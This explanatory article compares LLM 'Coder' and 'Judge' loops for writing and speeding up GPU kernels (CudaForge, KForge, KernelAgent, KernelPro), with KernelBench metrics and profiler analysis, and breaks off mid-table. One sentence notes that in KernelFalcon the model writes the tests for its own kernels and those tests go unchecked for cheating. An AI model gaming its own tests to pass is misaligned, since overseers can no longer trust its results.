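# Separate Judge Models for LLM Coders: Correctness Feedback, Optimisation Feedback and Multi-Round Refinement

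## How a code-writing model is tested, timed and asked to try again

Large language models can write computer programs, but the first attempt is often wrong or slow. A common remedy is to run the program, pass the results to a model called the Coder, and have it write a new version, repeating this several times. In self-refinement, the Coder reads its own test results and decides what to change. Other loops add a Judge, a second model call that reads the program and its results, then writes the Coder short advice. A round is one cycle of writing, testing, advice and rewriting. The advice can be correctness feedback, which explains why a program fails to compile, crashes or gives wrong output, or optimisation feedback, which explains how to make a working program faster.

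Much of the research on Judges concerns code for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in machine learning. GPU code suits this research because a machine can check both whether the output is right and how long the code takes to run.

The loop dates from 2023. That March, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model draft an answer, criticise it and revise it; making slow programs faster was one of their seven tasks. In April, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, had the model repair its code using the results of running it. They cite Reflexion (Shinn and colleagues, 2023) among the works in which a model critiques its own output. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classifies Self-Refine as test-time scaling because it improves answers with extra computation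 when the model is used, without changing the model's training.

### Kernels, and why a correct one can be slow

A kernel is a function that runs on a GPU, such as a matrix multiplication. Launching one starts many threads at once, often millions, all running the same code on different pieces of the data. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* describes how the hardware organises them. Threads run in groups of 32, called warps, which move through the code in step. Warps belong to larger thread blocks, and each block runs on one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors. Every multiprocessor can access the large but slow global memory, and each also has its own small on-chip memory, which its threads can access very quickly.

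A lot of code is slow because it reads from global memory when it could reuse data in on-chip memory. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) shows a sample task that multiplies a matrix A, with 256 rows and 131,072 columns, by a matrix B with those dimensions reversed. It also shows a model's answer, a kernel that takes the most obvious approach. Each of the 65,536 entries of the result gets its own thread, which multiplies the numbers in a row of A by those in a column of B and adds up the products. This method is correct, but it requests every number in both matrices 256 times, and each request goes to global memory unless a cache holds the number. An experienced programmer would have each thread block copy small tiles of A and B into on-chip memory and reuse them there, which gives the same answer with far fewer reads from global memory. Another standard technique is fusion,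 which does several operations inside one kernel so that the intermediate results don't have to be written to global memory and read back.

Whether such a change helps depends on what is holding the kernel up. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* gives a simple model. A kernel spends some time moving data and some time doing arithmetic, and since a GPU can overlap the two, the total is roughly the longer of them:

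$$T \approx \max\left(\frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{memory bandwidth}},\ \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{arithmetic rate}}\right)$$

If the memory term is larger, the kernel is memory-bound. If the arithmetic term is larger, it is compute-bound (NVIDIA writes "math limited"). Which term is larger depends on how many operations the kernel performs per byte. On a V100, an older NVIDIA chip, the break-even point lies between 40 and 139 operations per byte, depending on whether the data sits on or off the chip. ReLU, a step in neural networks that replaces negative numbers with zero, performs only 0.25 operations per byte, so it is memory-bound. A typical linear layer is compute-bound when it processes 512 inputs together, at 315 operations per byte, but memory-bound when it processes a single input, at 1 operation per byte.

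*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, calculates the minimum time needed to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on the newer H100. The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and the data transfer at least 0.029. An ideal kernel for this task is compute-bound, so reducing its memory traffic further would barely speed it up.

These calculations assume that the kernel reads each input once. The naive multiplication above reads them repeatedly, so it may be memory-bound on a task that should be compute-bound. A kernel can also fall short of both limits because it has too little parallel work. NVIDIA gives the example of launching a single thread that performs 16,000 operations, which is compute-bound according to the formula but leaves nearly the whole chip idle. The formula gives a first guess, but finding out what a particular kernel is doing requires measurement.

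### What a profiler reports

A profiler measures how a program uses the hardware while it runs. Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler for kernels, intercepts a kernel at launch and reads counters in the GPU, replaying the kernel when one pass cannot collect everything. The list of available metrics is huge. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* explains them, and a few are enough to show what a Judge has to work with:

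- **Throughput** is the percentage of the theoretical maximum that the memory system, or the arithmetic hardware, achieved. Memory near its ceiling with arithmetic far below suggests a memory-bound kernel.
- **Occupancy** is the number of warps active on a multiprocessor as a share of the most it could hold. When it is low, the GPU has little other work to switch to while a warp waits for data.
- **Stall reasons** record why warps could not issue their next instruction. A "barrier" stall means that a warp was waiting for its siblings to reach a synchronisation point. A "long scoreboard" stall usually means that it was waiting for data from global memory.

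Someone still has to work out from these numbers what, if anything, to change. Higher occupancy does not always make a kernel faster, and NVIDIA advises programmers to look at stall reasons only if the schedulers fail to issue an instruction every cycle. AMD's *Performance guidelines* set out the routine for human engineers: profile the code, work out whether the kernel is compute-bound or memory-bound, apply a fix aimed at that bottleneck, and profile again. A Judge that writes optimisation feedback diagnoses the bottleneck and leaves the fix to the Coder.

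### KernelBench

Studies of these loops on GPU code usually use KernelBench, a shared set of 250 tasks that Ouyang and colleagues released in February 2025. Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the exact shape of the inputs. The model must return a replacement that computes the same thing faster.

Level 1 of *KernelBench* contains 100 single operations, such as a convolution or a matrix multiplication. Level 2 contains 100 short sequences, such as a convolution followed by a ReLU and an added bias, where fusing the operations can improve speed. Level 3 contains 50 whole neural networks, including AlexNet. The *KernelBench* announcement from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab also lists 20 "aspirational" tasks as Level 4. Tasks are grouped more by size than by difficulty. For single operations, PyTorch already calls expert-tuned, often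 closed-source kernels, so a Level 1 task can be easy to get right but very hard to speed up.

Version 0.1 of the benchmark later resized tasks in Levels 1 and 2 to run for 1 to 15 milliseconds on an H100, because some had finished so quickly that the time taken to launch the kernel dominated the measurement. Speedups from before and after that change are not strictly comparable. *InCoder-32B* (2026), which presents a code model for industrial uses, still reports results using the original structure of 250 tasks in three levels.

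"Faster than PyTorch" can refer to either of two baselines. PyTorch's default, eager mode, executes operations as the program reaches them, calling a ready-made kernel for each. torch.compile analyses the computation beforehand and rewrites it, fusing operations where its rules allow, and is usually harder to beat. With one attempt per task, OpenAI's o1 model beat eager mode on 24% of Level 2 tasks and 12% of Level 3 tasks, but beat torch.compile on only 19% and 4%. On Level 1, torch.compile was the easier baseline: o1 beat it on 28% of tasks and eager mode on 10%, because torch.compile adds an overhead that is large relative to the running time of small kernels. Ouyang and colleagues use eager mode for most of their analysis.

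### One round, start to finish

The Coder receives a prompt with the PyTorch reference and a small worked example, and writes a new program with its own kernels. A compiler then builds the program or stops with an error. If the build succeeds, the test harness runs the reference and the new program on the same random inputs and compares their outputs. The comparison normally allows a small tolerance, because summing floating-point numbers in a different order changes the last digits.

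KernelBench tests each generated kernel on five sets of random inputs. Passing is evidence of correctness but not proof, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always agree. Five sets may still be enough to catch ordinary mistakes, since no verdict changed when Ouyang and colleagues tested a sample of 100 generated kernels on 100 sets.

If a program is correct, the harness runs it three times to warm up, then times 100 more runs and takes the average. The speedup is the reference's running time divided by the new program's, so a drop from 2 milliseconds to 1 is a speedup of 2. A speedup below 1 means the new program is slower.

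In KernelBench's refinement experiments, which have no Judge, the Coder gets its previous program back with the raw error output or, if the program passed, its running time. One variant adds a profiler's breakdown of where the time went. A loop with a Judge adds another model call before the Coder revises. In *CudaForge* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the Judge gives correctness feedback if the program failed; if it passed, the program is profiled with Nsight Compute and the Judge gives optimisation feedback. The Coder then rewrites the program, and the next round begins.

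Both teams use a standard limit of ten rounds and score the best correct program from any round, whereas Self-Refine returned the final draft. Because the best program counts, a bad revision uses up a round but cannot lower the score. The loop can only stall, meaning that further rounds no longer improve on the best program found.

### Scoring the results

The correctness rate is the share of tasks for which the loop yields a program that passes the tests. To count speed as well, Ouyang and colleagues define

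$$\text{fast}_p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(\text{correct}_i \wedge \text{speedup}_i > p\right)$$

N is the number of tasks, and the bracket equals 1 when a program is correct and its speedup exceeds p, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the correctness rate when p is 0 and fast₁, the most quoted figure, when p is 1. The fast₁ figure is the share of all tasks with a program that is both correct and faster than the reference.

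The original measure is a share of all tasks, but Zhang and colleagues define it as a share of the correct kernels only, which would inflate the score of any system that fails often. They appear to have used the original definition anyway, because their reported 70.8% is exactly 177 of 250 tasks, and no whole number out of their 244 correct programs rounds to that figure.

Since fast₁ treats a 1% gain and a tenfold gain alike, papers also report an average speedup, and here the choice of average can change the story. Take an invented case in which a loop produces four correct programs, with speedups of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 10. The mean is their sum divided by four, 3.25. The median, halfway between the two middle values, is 1.05. The geometric mean is the fourth root of their product, about 1.77. Now add a fifth task on which the loop failed, and score the failure as a speedup of zero:

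| Measure | Four correct programs | With a fifth, failed task |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rate | 100% | 80% |
| fast₁ | 50% | 40% |
| Mean speedup | 3.25 | 2.60 |
| Median speedup | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Geometric mean | 1.77 | 0 |

The mean of 3.25 doesn't represent any of the four programs, since three run at about the same speed as the reference and one is ten times faster. The median represents the typical task fairly but doesn't reflect the one large speedup. The geometric mean suits ratios because a doubling and a halving cancel out to 1, whereas the ordinary mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. But a single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so anyone using it has to drop the failures or give them some other value. Ouyang and colleagues got similarly lopsided results in their single-attempt runs, where the median speedup of correct kernels was below 1 on Levels 1 and 3, but one Level 1 kernel was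 more than ten times faster than PyTorch.

### What "separate" can mean

People use "separate judge" for three different arrangements, and evidence for one need not carry over to the others.

The Judge may be a second call to the same model. Zhang and colleagues use OpenAI's o3 in both roles by default. The roles then differ only in their prompt and context, so any gaps in o3's training on GPUs affect both.

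The Judge may instead be a different model from the Coder. The same team, for example, kept o3 as the Coder and used GPT-5 as the Judge. A different model can add knowledge the Coder lacks, but it also makes the comparison harder to interpret, since any gain may come mostly from adding a stronger model rather than from splitting the roles.

The Judge may instead be a model trained as a critic, with its weights adjusted on examples of good and bad criticism. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) tuned the prompts of three checking models, each on a set of 30 correct and incorrect kernels, but did not change the models' weights. These checkers also do a narrower job than a Judge, because they vote on whether a kernel looks correct before it takes up GPU time but do not tell the Coder how to improve it.

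Separating these effects requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to measure its contribution. The cleanest test of splitting the Judge from the Coder would compare self-refinement with a Judge that uses the same model as the Coder, giving both setups the same profiler metrics and the same total number of model calls. Matching only the number of rounds would give the Judge setup more calls, because the Judge adds one to every round in which it gives advice.

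## The case for a separate judge that first corrects and then optimises

Engineers who tune GPU code by hand usually get a plain version working before they repeatedly profile it and fix bottlenecks. In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Minnesota released CudaForge, which copies this routine with two model calls, a Coder and a Judge.

Zhang and colleagues' main complaint about earlier systems is that the models had to guess. Kevin-32B, which other researchers trained with reinforcement learning to write kernels, revises its code knowing only how fast the last attempt ran. They call this "blind exploration" because a slow time doesn't identify the cause, which profiler metrics can help narrow down. They also argue for dividing the work of writing a kernel from that of finding out why it is slow. The two tasks take different kinds of reasoning, and in their view a model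 that does both at once is more likely to overlook errors and inefficiencies. Finally, they treat correctness as a prerequisite, since advice about speed is mostly useless for a program that doesn't run.

### From the first attempt to the final kernel

In round one, the Coder works from the usual KernelBench prompt, without advice. It may replace some operations and keep others, fuse several into one kernel, or change the algorithm. The result passes if it compiles and its outputs match the reference to within 0.0001.

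If the kernel fails the tests, the Judge works in correction mode and receives the error log, the PyTorch reference and the faulty kernel. If it passes, the Judge works in optimisation mode and receives the reference, the kernel, the profiler metrics and a description of the GPU, including its memory bandwidth and how many registers each thread may use. The harness, not a model, decides whether a kernel is correct, and the Judge's role in correctness is only to explain failures.

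The Coder's next prompt also depends on the mode, though it always includes the old code. In a repair round, the prompt adds the raw error log and the Judge's account of the problem. In an optimisation round, it adds the GPU's specifications and the Judge's suggestion, with an instruction to apply that suggestion strictly. The Coder can therefore check the Judge's account of a bug against the error log, but it has no profiler metrics for checking the suggested optimisation.

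The system returns the fastest correct kernel from its ten rounds, but each round starts from the latest program rather than the best one. If a rewrite makes the kernel slower, the Coder continues from the slower version. An optimisation that breaks the kernel takes up at least two rounds, one to break it and one to repair it.

### One change per round, and no memory

The prompts limit the Judge to three short fields and forbid lists of alternatives and generic advice. In correction mode, the Judge must report only the problem that most changes the output, giving the issue (at most 20 words), why it matters (at most 35) and a hint for the smallest fix (at most 20). In optimisation mode, it must name one bottleneck (at most 30 words), one method (at most 35) and a plan for the change (at most 35). The Judge replies in JSON so that a program can extract the fields and pass them to the Coder.

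Zhang and colleagues say that this keeps each round focused on one critical bottleneck, as a human expert would. Also, if the Coder changes the tile size, the memory layout and the number of threads all at once and the kernel slows down, the next measurement can't show which change caused the slowdown.

Other groups have settled on similar rules. The optimisation agent in *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) forms one hypothesis from profiler evidence, then edits a single category of code, such as tiling, prefetching or synchronisation, before testing again. *EGG* (2026) also has a profiling agent that picks one optimisation, but its prompt instructs the agent to decide first whether any optimisation is worthwhile. CudaForge's optimisation prompt doesn't include that option, so the Judge has to propose a change even to a kernel that is already close to the hardware's limit.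 The agreement among designers suggests that making one suggestion at a time is useful but doesn't test it, and Zhang and colleagues never tried a Judge that makes two or three suggestions at once.

Neither model call includes the conversation history. The Coder gets only its previous kernel, the latest feedback and the task. Zhang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the Coder often hallucinated code when the prompt contained the entire dialogue, and that the longer prompts cost more. The drawback of leaving out the history is that the Judge may recommend in round eight something that already failed in round five.

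### How 24 metrics were chosen

Nsight Compute reports far more metrics than a short diagnosis can use. Before running CudaForge, Zhang and colleagues selected a fixed set of 24 with a statistical filter rather than an engineer's list.

They started with a few representative tasks, such as a two-dimensional convolution and a matrix multiplication. For each task they ran o3 through 100 cycles of self-refinement, collected the kernels that worked and kept ten with the widest spread between fastest and slowest. They profiled those ten, dropped metrics that largely duplicated one another, and calculated the Pearson correlation between each remaining metric and the running time:

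$$r_{m,i} = \frac{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})(t_k - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_k (x_k - \bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (t_k - \bar{t})^2}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the value of metric $m$ on kernel $k$ of task $i$, $t_k$ is that kernel's running time, and the bars denote averages over the ten kernels. A correlation near 1 means the metric rises with running time, and one near −1 means it falls as running time rises. For each task they kept the 20 metrics with the largest absolute correlations.

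To get one list for all tasks, they averaged the size of each metric's correlation over the $n$ tasks:

$$S_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |r_{m,i}|$$

A metric was kept if it appeared on several tasks' lists, always with the same sign, and its $S_m$ was above the 75th percentile of the candidates. The 24 selected metrics cover memory traffic, cache hit rates, limits on occupancy, use of the arithmetic units and five stall reasons. The Judge receives all 24 each time and is instructed to base its diagnosis on the three or four that matter most.

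This filter finds metrics that accompany slowness, whether or not they explain it. On the convolution task, the number of cycles for which the multiprocessors were active had a correlation of 1.000 with running time. It made the final list even though it is practically running time in another unit and so can't point to a fix. The hit rate of the L2 cache, a store of recently used data that the whole chip shares, had a correlation with running time of 0.84 on the convolution and 0.95 on a sparse matrix multiplication, so kernels with higher hit rates tended to be slower. Cache hits don't slow kernels down. More likely, slow kernels request the same data repeatedly, and the repeated requests hit the cache. The Judge needs enough GPU knowledge to interpret the hit rate this way.

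Ten kernels per task is also a small sample, and choosing them for their extreme speeds tends to inflate the correlations. The 24 may still be a good set, but the correlations only shorten the list, and the diagnosis still depends on the knowledge encoded in the Judge's model.

### A worked example: cross-entropy loss

Zhang and colleagues follow one Level 1 task through ten rounds. Cross-entropy loss measures how far a classifier's scores are from the right answer. For one input with scores $z_1, \dots, z_C$, of which $z_y$ belongs to the correct class, a numerically safe way to compute it is

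$$\text{loss} = \log \sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{z_j - z_{\max}} + z_{\max} - z_y$$

The kernel has to find the largest score and then add up the exponentials. Both steps are reductions, in which many threads each hold part of the data and combine their parts into a single number.

The first kernel combined the numbers through on-chip shared memory, so threads had to stop at a barrier 16 times and wait for the rest of their block. In round 2 the profile showed 23.7% of active warps stalled at barriers, and the Judge advised using warp-level shuffles. These instructions let the 32 threads of a warp read values from one another's registers, so each warp can reduce its own share without waiting for the block. A final step then combines the warps' results. The change cut barriers from 16 to 2, and speedup rose from 1.66 to 2.42.

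The round 4 kernel failed its test, and the error message alone would have shown the Coder little more than that the outputs did not match. In round 5 the Judge read the code and found that thread 0 was using `target_logit` (the score $z_y$ in the formula), which had never received a value in that thread. It suggested broadcasting the value to thread 0 with another shuffle, and the mismatch disappeared.

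The next two rounds dealt with waiting for global memory. In round 6 the "long scoreboard" stall metric was about 65%. The Judge attributed this to heavy register use, which limited each multiprocessor to about 48 active warps, and recommended using fewer registers to allow about 64. In round 7 the metric had risen to about 71%. This time the Judge attributed the stalls to the kernel reading all the scores from global memory a second time after finding the maximum, and recommended keeping them in shared memory after the first read. Over these two rounds speedup rose from 3.44 to about 3.76.

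The round 6 diagnosis looks wrong. The study's default card is an Ada-generation NVIDIA RTX 6000, which holds at most 48 warps per multiprocessor. If the example ran on that card, the multiprocessors were already full and could not have reached 64 warps. The loop can still work despite such mistakes because the winning kernel is chosen by measured run time, not by the Judge. For the same reason, a rising speedup doesn't prove that the Judge understood the bottleneck.

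### Results and cost

With o3 as both Coder and Judge, CudaForge produced a correct kernel for 97.6% of KernelBench's 250 tasks, with a mean speedup of 1.68 over the PyTorch reference. These are the figures that Zhang and colleagues report for the RTX 6000:

| System and tasks | Correctness rate | Median speedup | Mean speedup | fast₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, one attempt, all levels | 57.6% | 0.39 | 0.68 | 31.6% |
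| CudaForge, all levels | 97.6% | 1.11 | 1.68 | 70.8% |
| CudaForge, Level 1 | 96% | 1.04 | 1.45 | 54% |
| CudaForge, Level 2 | 100% | 1.12 | 2.10 | 89% |
| CudaForge, Level 3 | 96% | 1.08 | 1.28 | 68% |

CudaForge does much better than a single attempt, but it had ten attempts. When o3 refined its own work for ten rounds without a Judge, it got 90.8% of the tasks right, so most of the gain in correctness doesn't require a Judge.

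The median CudaForge kernel ran about 11% faster than PyTorch, a much smaller speedup than the mean. On Level 2, the mean speedup was 2.10×, but three quarters of the tasks were at or below 1.43×, so a minority of very large speedups pulled the average up. The cross-entropy kernel is also an outlier within Level 1. Its speedup was 3.76×, whereas three quarters of the tasks on that level were at or below 1.75×.

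CudaForge took an average of 26.5 minutes on a single RTX 6000 and about $0.30 in model fees to generate a kernel, across a sample of 25 tasks. The time includes compiling, running and profiling as well as the model calls. Zhang and colleagues cite about $5 and six hours of H100 time per kernel for the system by Lange and colleagues, which samples many kernels from several models and filters them. On Levels 1 and 2, that system reached 95% correctness and a mean speedup of 1.49, against 98% and 1.78 for CudaForge. The figures for the Lange system come from its published paper because the code was not available to rerun. Differences in set-up probably don't account for the whole gap in cost, but they could account for the gap in speedup.

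The comparison with Kevin-32B is also loose. On an H200, the GPU that Kevin's developers used, CudaForge reached 98% correctness and a 1.66× speedup on Levels 1 and 2, against Kevin's published 82% and 1.10×. But Kevin's scores come from its developers' own benchmark. Zhang and colleagues describe that benchmark as comparable in difficulty, but concede that a fully fair comparison is impossible.

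They also ran the 25-task sample on four GPUs, and every task ended with a correct kernel on every card. Mean speedup was 1.84 on the data-centre A100, 1.77 on the data-centre RTX 6000, and about 1.3 on the desktop RTX 4090 and 3090. Zhang and colleagues credit the GPU specifications and profiler metrics in the Judge's prompt, which let it tailor its advice to the card. That may be right, but they never ran the loop on the other cards without that information. Fusing operations and avoiding repeated reads tend to help on any GPU, so a Judge that gave the same advice for every card might have done nearly as well.

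CudaForge did worse on whole networks in a later test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reran it on an H200 for *StitchCUDA*, a paper that shares several authors with CudaForge. On Levels 1 and 2, it solved 90% of the tasks with a mean speedup of 2.22. On Level 3, it solved only 60%, and its mean speedup was 0.87, which is slower than PyTorch. The original paper had reported 96% and 1.26 for Level 3 on the same type of GPU. The gap is wide, although the two results do not cover the same tasks, because Li and colleagues drew their own Level 3 test set from the benchmark.

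Li and colleagues attribute this to CudaForge working on one kernel at a time, while the speed of a whole network also depends on which operations share a kernel and how data moves between the processor and the GPU. StitchCUDA therefore adds a Planner, which profiles the reference program and splits the job into subtasks. A Verifier does the Judge's work, giving fixes while tests fail and optimisation advice once they pass. It finds the kernel that takes the most GPU time, then examines it closely. StitchCUDA reached 90% and 1.50 on Level 3, but Li and colleagues also trained its Coder with reinforcement learning, so these results can't be attributed to the Planner alone.

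### KForge: a separate model for speed only

Sereda, St. John and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Gimlet Labs, developed a similar loop in *KForge* at about the same time. It alternates between functional passes, which continue until the program works, and optimisation passes to make it faster. The important difference from CudaForge is that the Coder gets the test results directly during functional passes, with no second model to interpret them. KForge uses its second model, the performance analysis agent, only when there is a working program to speed up.

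In symbols, the analysis agent $G$ and the Coder $F$ take turns:

$$r_{t-1} = G(o,\, k_{t-1},\, v), \qquad k_t = F(p,\, k_{t-1},\, r_{t-1})$$

The agent receives its instructions $o$, the current program $k_{t-1}$ and the profiling data $v$, and returns one recommendation $r_{t-1}$. The Coder receives the task prompt $p$, the same program and the recommendation, but not the profiling data, and writes the next program $k_t$.

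Sereda and colleagues give two reasons for the split. The first is that profiler output is long and mostly irrelevant. They cite earlier research in which models' accuracy at finding relevant information dropped to 50% with 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input, compared with inputs of under 1,000. The second is that the two jobs may need different models. Apple provides no programming interface for reading GPU profiles on a Mac, so KForge runs a script that clicks through Apple's Xcode software and takes screenshots. A text-only model such as DeepSeek-R1 can write the kernels but cannot read the screenshots. This practical reason holds whether or not separation improves the models' reasoning.

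The 2025 paper includes a direct test of the analysis agent. On Apple GPUs, Sereda and colleagues gave each of three models five rounds, once with the agent's recommendations and once without. The figures are fast₁ against PyTorch's eager mode:

| Coder | Level 1, without → with | Level 2, without → with | Level 3, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 12.1% → 13.2% | 42.3% → 50.0% | 10% → 16% |
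| o3 | 46.2% → 41.8% | 32.1% → 47.4% | 22% → 28% |
| GPT-5 | 57.1% → 53.8% | 71.8% → 75.6% | 34% → 44% |

The recommendations helped all three models on Levels 2 and 3, where there are several operations to rearrange, but made o3 and GPT-5 slightly worse on single operations. GPT-5's gain on Level 3 amounts to five of the 50 tasks. The pattern disappeared when Sereda and colleagues counted only programs at least 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch. On NVIDIA GPUs, only GPT-5 benefited consistently. With profiling advice, 11% of its Level 3 programs ran at least 1.5 times as fast as torch.compile's. These results give some support for a separate performance model, but much less than one might expect from CudaForge's headline numbers.

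Sereda, Bartan and colleagues (2026) tested KForge against harder baselines in a second paper, *KForge*. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and extended the system to hardware from four vendors. On NVIDIA's B200, they replaced three kernels in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own software for running language models, which its engineers have tuned for years. The new kernels ranged from marginally slower than the originals to 1.43 times as fast, and the language model they tested, gpt-oss-20b, produced 2.12% more tokens per second. This gain is small but carefully measured. The team fixed the GPU's clock speed and switched off a component that picked different kernels from run to run, then averaged seven runs that varied by less than 0.1%.

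On Intel's Arc B580, which has few hand-tuned kernels, the same system reached a geometric mean speedup of 5.13x on 37 Level 2 tasks, each a matrix multiplication followed by smaller operations. The baseline was the faster of eager mode and torch.compile. Much of the gain came from fusion, and some came from doing the multiplications in 16-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. The difference between 2% and 413% has more to do with the quality of the existing kernels than with the loop. Sereda and colleagues did not rerun either case without the analysis agent, so we don't know how much it contributed to either result.

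### KernelAgent: several specialists and a shared memory

The PyTorch team split the work further, starting from its *KernelFalcon* system, which handles only correctness. For each part of a program, several workers, four by default, write and repair their own versions in parallel. Each worker gets only its own error messages, and the system keeps the first version that passes its test. The team reports correct programs for all 250 KernelBench tasks. No separate Judge explains the bugs, so raw error messages and enough parallel attempts are apparently enough for the correction half of what CudaForge does. However, the model writes the test for its own kernel, and the team does not check those tests for cheating.

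PyTorch's *KernelAgent* adds an optimisation stage that divides the Judge's job among several agents. A profiling agent runs Nsight Compute, then a judging agent classifies the bottleneck and cites the supporting metrics. An analysing agent recommends fixes, using the GPU's specifications and a database of known optimisation patterns. An orchestrating agent compares these fixes with the record of past attempts and decides which to explore. Several workers try different fixes in parallel, and a benchmarking agent checks and times the results. In CudaForge, a single reply of at most 100 words contains both the diagnosis and the recommendation.

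KernelAgent also drops CudaForge's rule against keeping a memory of earlier rounds. After each round it records whether the diagnosis was right, whether the fix worked and what to avoid. In one published example, a fix meant to reduce time spent waiting for memory slowed the kernel by 37.4%. The system attributed the slowdown to larger tiles using up registers and shared memory, and recorded a warning against enlarging several tile dimensions and the number of pipeline stages together. Such notes address the problem of a Judge repeating its failed advice. Because they are short summaries, they also avoid most of the bulk that Zhang and colleagues found harmful in a full conversation history, so the two designs conflict less than they seem to.

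According to PyTorch, two optimisations can each fail alone but work well together. A loop that makes one change at a time and always continues from the latest kernel is poorly suited to finding such pairs. Keeping several good kernels is meant to solve this problem.

On the 100 Level 1 tasks, run on an H100, KernelAgent's kernels were 2.02 times as fast as the correctness-only system's, by geometric mean. They were 1.56 times as fast as torch.compile's on average, and faster on 65 of the 100 tasks. PyTorch also reports that they reached 89% of the hardware's limit. This figure is the higher of memory throughput and arithmetic throughput, each as a percentage of the chip's peak. It shows how busy the kernels kept the hardware, but that can include wasted work, such as moving the same data twice.

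The team's main example multiplies a matrix of 2,048 rows and 1,048,576 columns by a vector. The correctness-only kernel took 9.52 milliseconds, against 2.09 for torch.compile. Profiling showed that each thread block was using so many registers that few blocks could run at once. KernelAgent first reduced register use, which cut the time to 6.80 milliseconds. Reusing part of the vector from on-chip memory cut it to 6.20, and reading the matrix in a more regular pattern cut it to 4.03. Finally, a redesign that assigned each row to its own thread block cut the time to 1.95 milliseconds, slightly faster than torch.compile.

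For comparison, the team let Claude Opus 4.5 revise the kernel for eight rounds without hardware feedback, and its best time was 3.20 milliseconds. It kept adjusting the original design and never tried giving each row its own block. PyTorch attributes the difference to the combination of profiling, parallel exploration and shared notes. KernelAgent also ran eight rounds, but with four workers in each, so it had about four times as many chances to find the better design.

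## The case that interpreting the measurements is what counts

CudaForge's Judge receives 24 numbers and must interpret them without help. Several groups consider this the design's weak point. They think a second model that reads profiler output adds little unless something first selects the important numbers and turns them into concrete advice.

Gai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing CUDA like a Human*, go further and argue that giving a model raw profiler numbers makes its code worse. Their system is called KernelPro, and most of the team worked at Amazon Web Services. Like CudaForge's developers, they treat diagnosing a slow kernel and writing a fast one as different jobs. But they think diagnosis mostly follows rules that experts already know and often keep in personal scripts. Ordinary software can apply those rules the same way every time, whereas a model given the same profiler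 numbers may reach different diagnoses on different runs.

### How KernelPro turns counters into advice

Before the Coder writes anything, KernelPro's benchmarking agent reads the PyTorch reference and uses roofline analysis to estimate, from the operations per byte, whether the task should be memory-bound or compute-bound. The agent also profiles the reference program. If the measurement and the estimate disagree, KernelPro uses the estimate, because it reflects the limits of the task rather than the flaws of the current code.

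This classification determines which of 15 small diagnostic tools KernelPro runs later. Eight of the tools read Nsight Compute metrics, five read a timeline of the whole program, and two examine the machine instructions in the compiled kernel. KernelPro skips the tools that check tensor cores (the GPU's dedicated units for matrix multiplication) on memory-bound tasks, and skips those that check memory access on compute-bound tasks.

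Relying on the estimate is risky because this filter could switch off the memory tools when the Coder needs them. It would do so for the naive matrix multiplication described earlier, which is a compute-bound task with a memory-bound kernel. The filter seems looser in practice. In the team's 42-task experiment, the tensor-core advice appeared on every task and the advice on memory access patterns appeared on 37. The stated rule would allow this only if at least 37 of the 42 tasks counted as neither memory-bound nor compute-bound.

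Each tool has a list of required metrics, thresholds, a trigger and an analysis step that produces the advice. The advice includes a severity, a cause and a ranked list of fixes, with an estimate of the gain.

The tool for stalled warps shows how this works. It reads five percentages, one for each reason that warps might be waiting: memory dependencies, the short and long scoreboards, barriers and unresolved branches. If $m_s$ is the percentage for reason $s$, the tool finds the largest and compares it with a threshold:

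$$s^* = \arg\max_s m_s, \qquad \text{trigger if } m_{s^*} > 40\%$$

Above 60% the severity goes up. The text of the advice depends only on which reason is largest.

CudaForge's 24 metrics include the same five, so we can apply the tool by hand to its cross-entropy kernel. In round 6, the long-scoreboard figure was about 65%. The tool would trigger at its higher severity, report that warps are waiting for slow operations such as global memory reads, and recommend fetching data ahead of time and running more warps in parallel. In round 7 the figure was about 71%, and the tool's output would be the same. CudaForge's Judge, which also had the code, found that the kernel was reading every score from global memory twice, which a rule based on five percentages could not have found.

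In round 2, barrier stalls were at 23.7%, below both this tool's threshold and the 30% threshold of a companion tool that checks only barriers. Neither tool would have flagged barriers, although removing most of them made CudaForge's kernel much faster.

KernelPro covers some of these gaps with another model call. A profiling agent, effectively a Judge, receives the kernel, the metrics and the tools' advice, then writes prioritised recommendations for the Coder. The rules produce the first diagnosis, but the agent can add to it or overrule it.

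The tools that read machine instructions can resolve ambiguities in profiler metrics. If tensor-core use is 0%, the kernel may contain no tensor-core instructions, or it may call a library that does the multiplication in a separate kernel. Counting the instructions and checking for library calls distinguish the two cases. While KernelPro was tuning a kernel from a production training system, this check flagged 37 candidates that compiled and ran but never used the tensor cores. The final kernel was 1.23 times as fast as the version that human experts had tuned.

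### The 42-task ablation

Gai and colleagues tested the tools on 42 KernelBench tasks chosen for their relevance to transformers, the networks behind language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the kernels, which ran on A100 GPUs. The "no feedback" version still received compile errors and test failures, so it lacked only the profiling. A second version added about 50 raw Nsight Compute counters to the prompt, as plain names and values. The full version had those counters plus the classification and the tools.

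Every version got 15 runs per task, each with 30 iterations and two candidates per iteration. That made up to 900 programs per task, and only the best one counted. The team turned off KernelPro's usual tree search for this test and capped very large speedups.

| Feedback | Tasks solved | Geometric mean speedup | Arithmetic mean speedup | Tasks above 1.5× |
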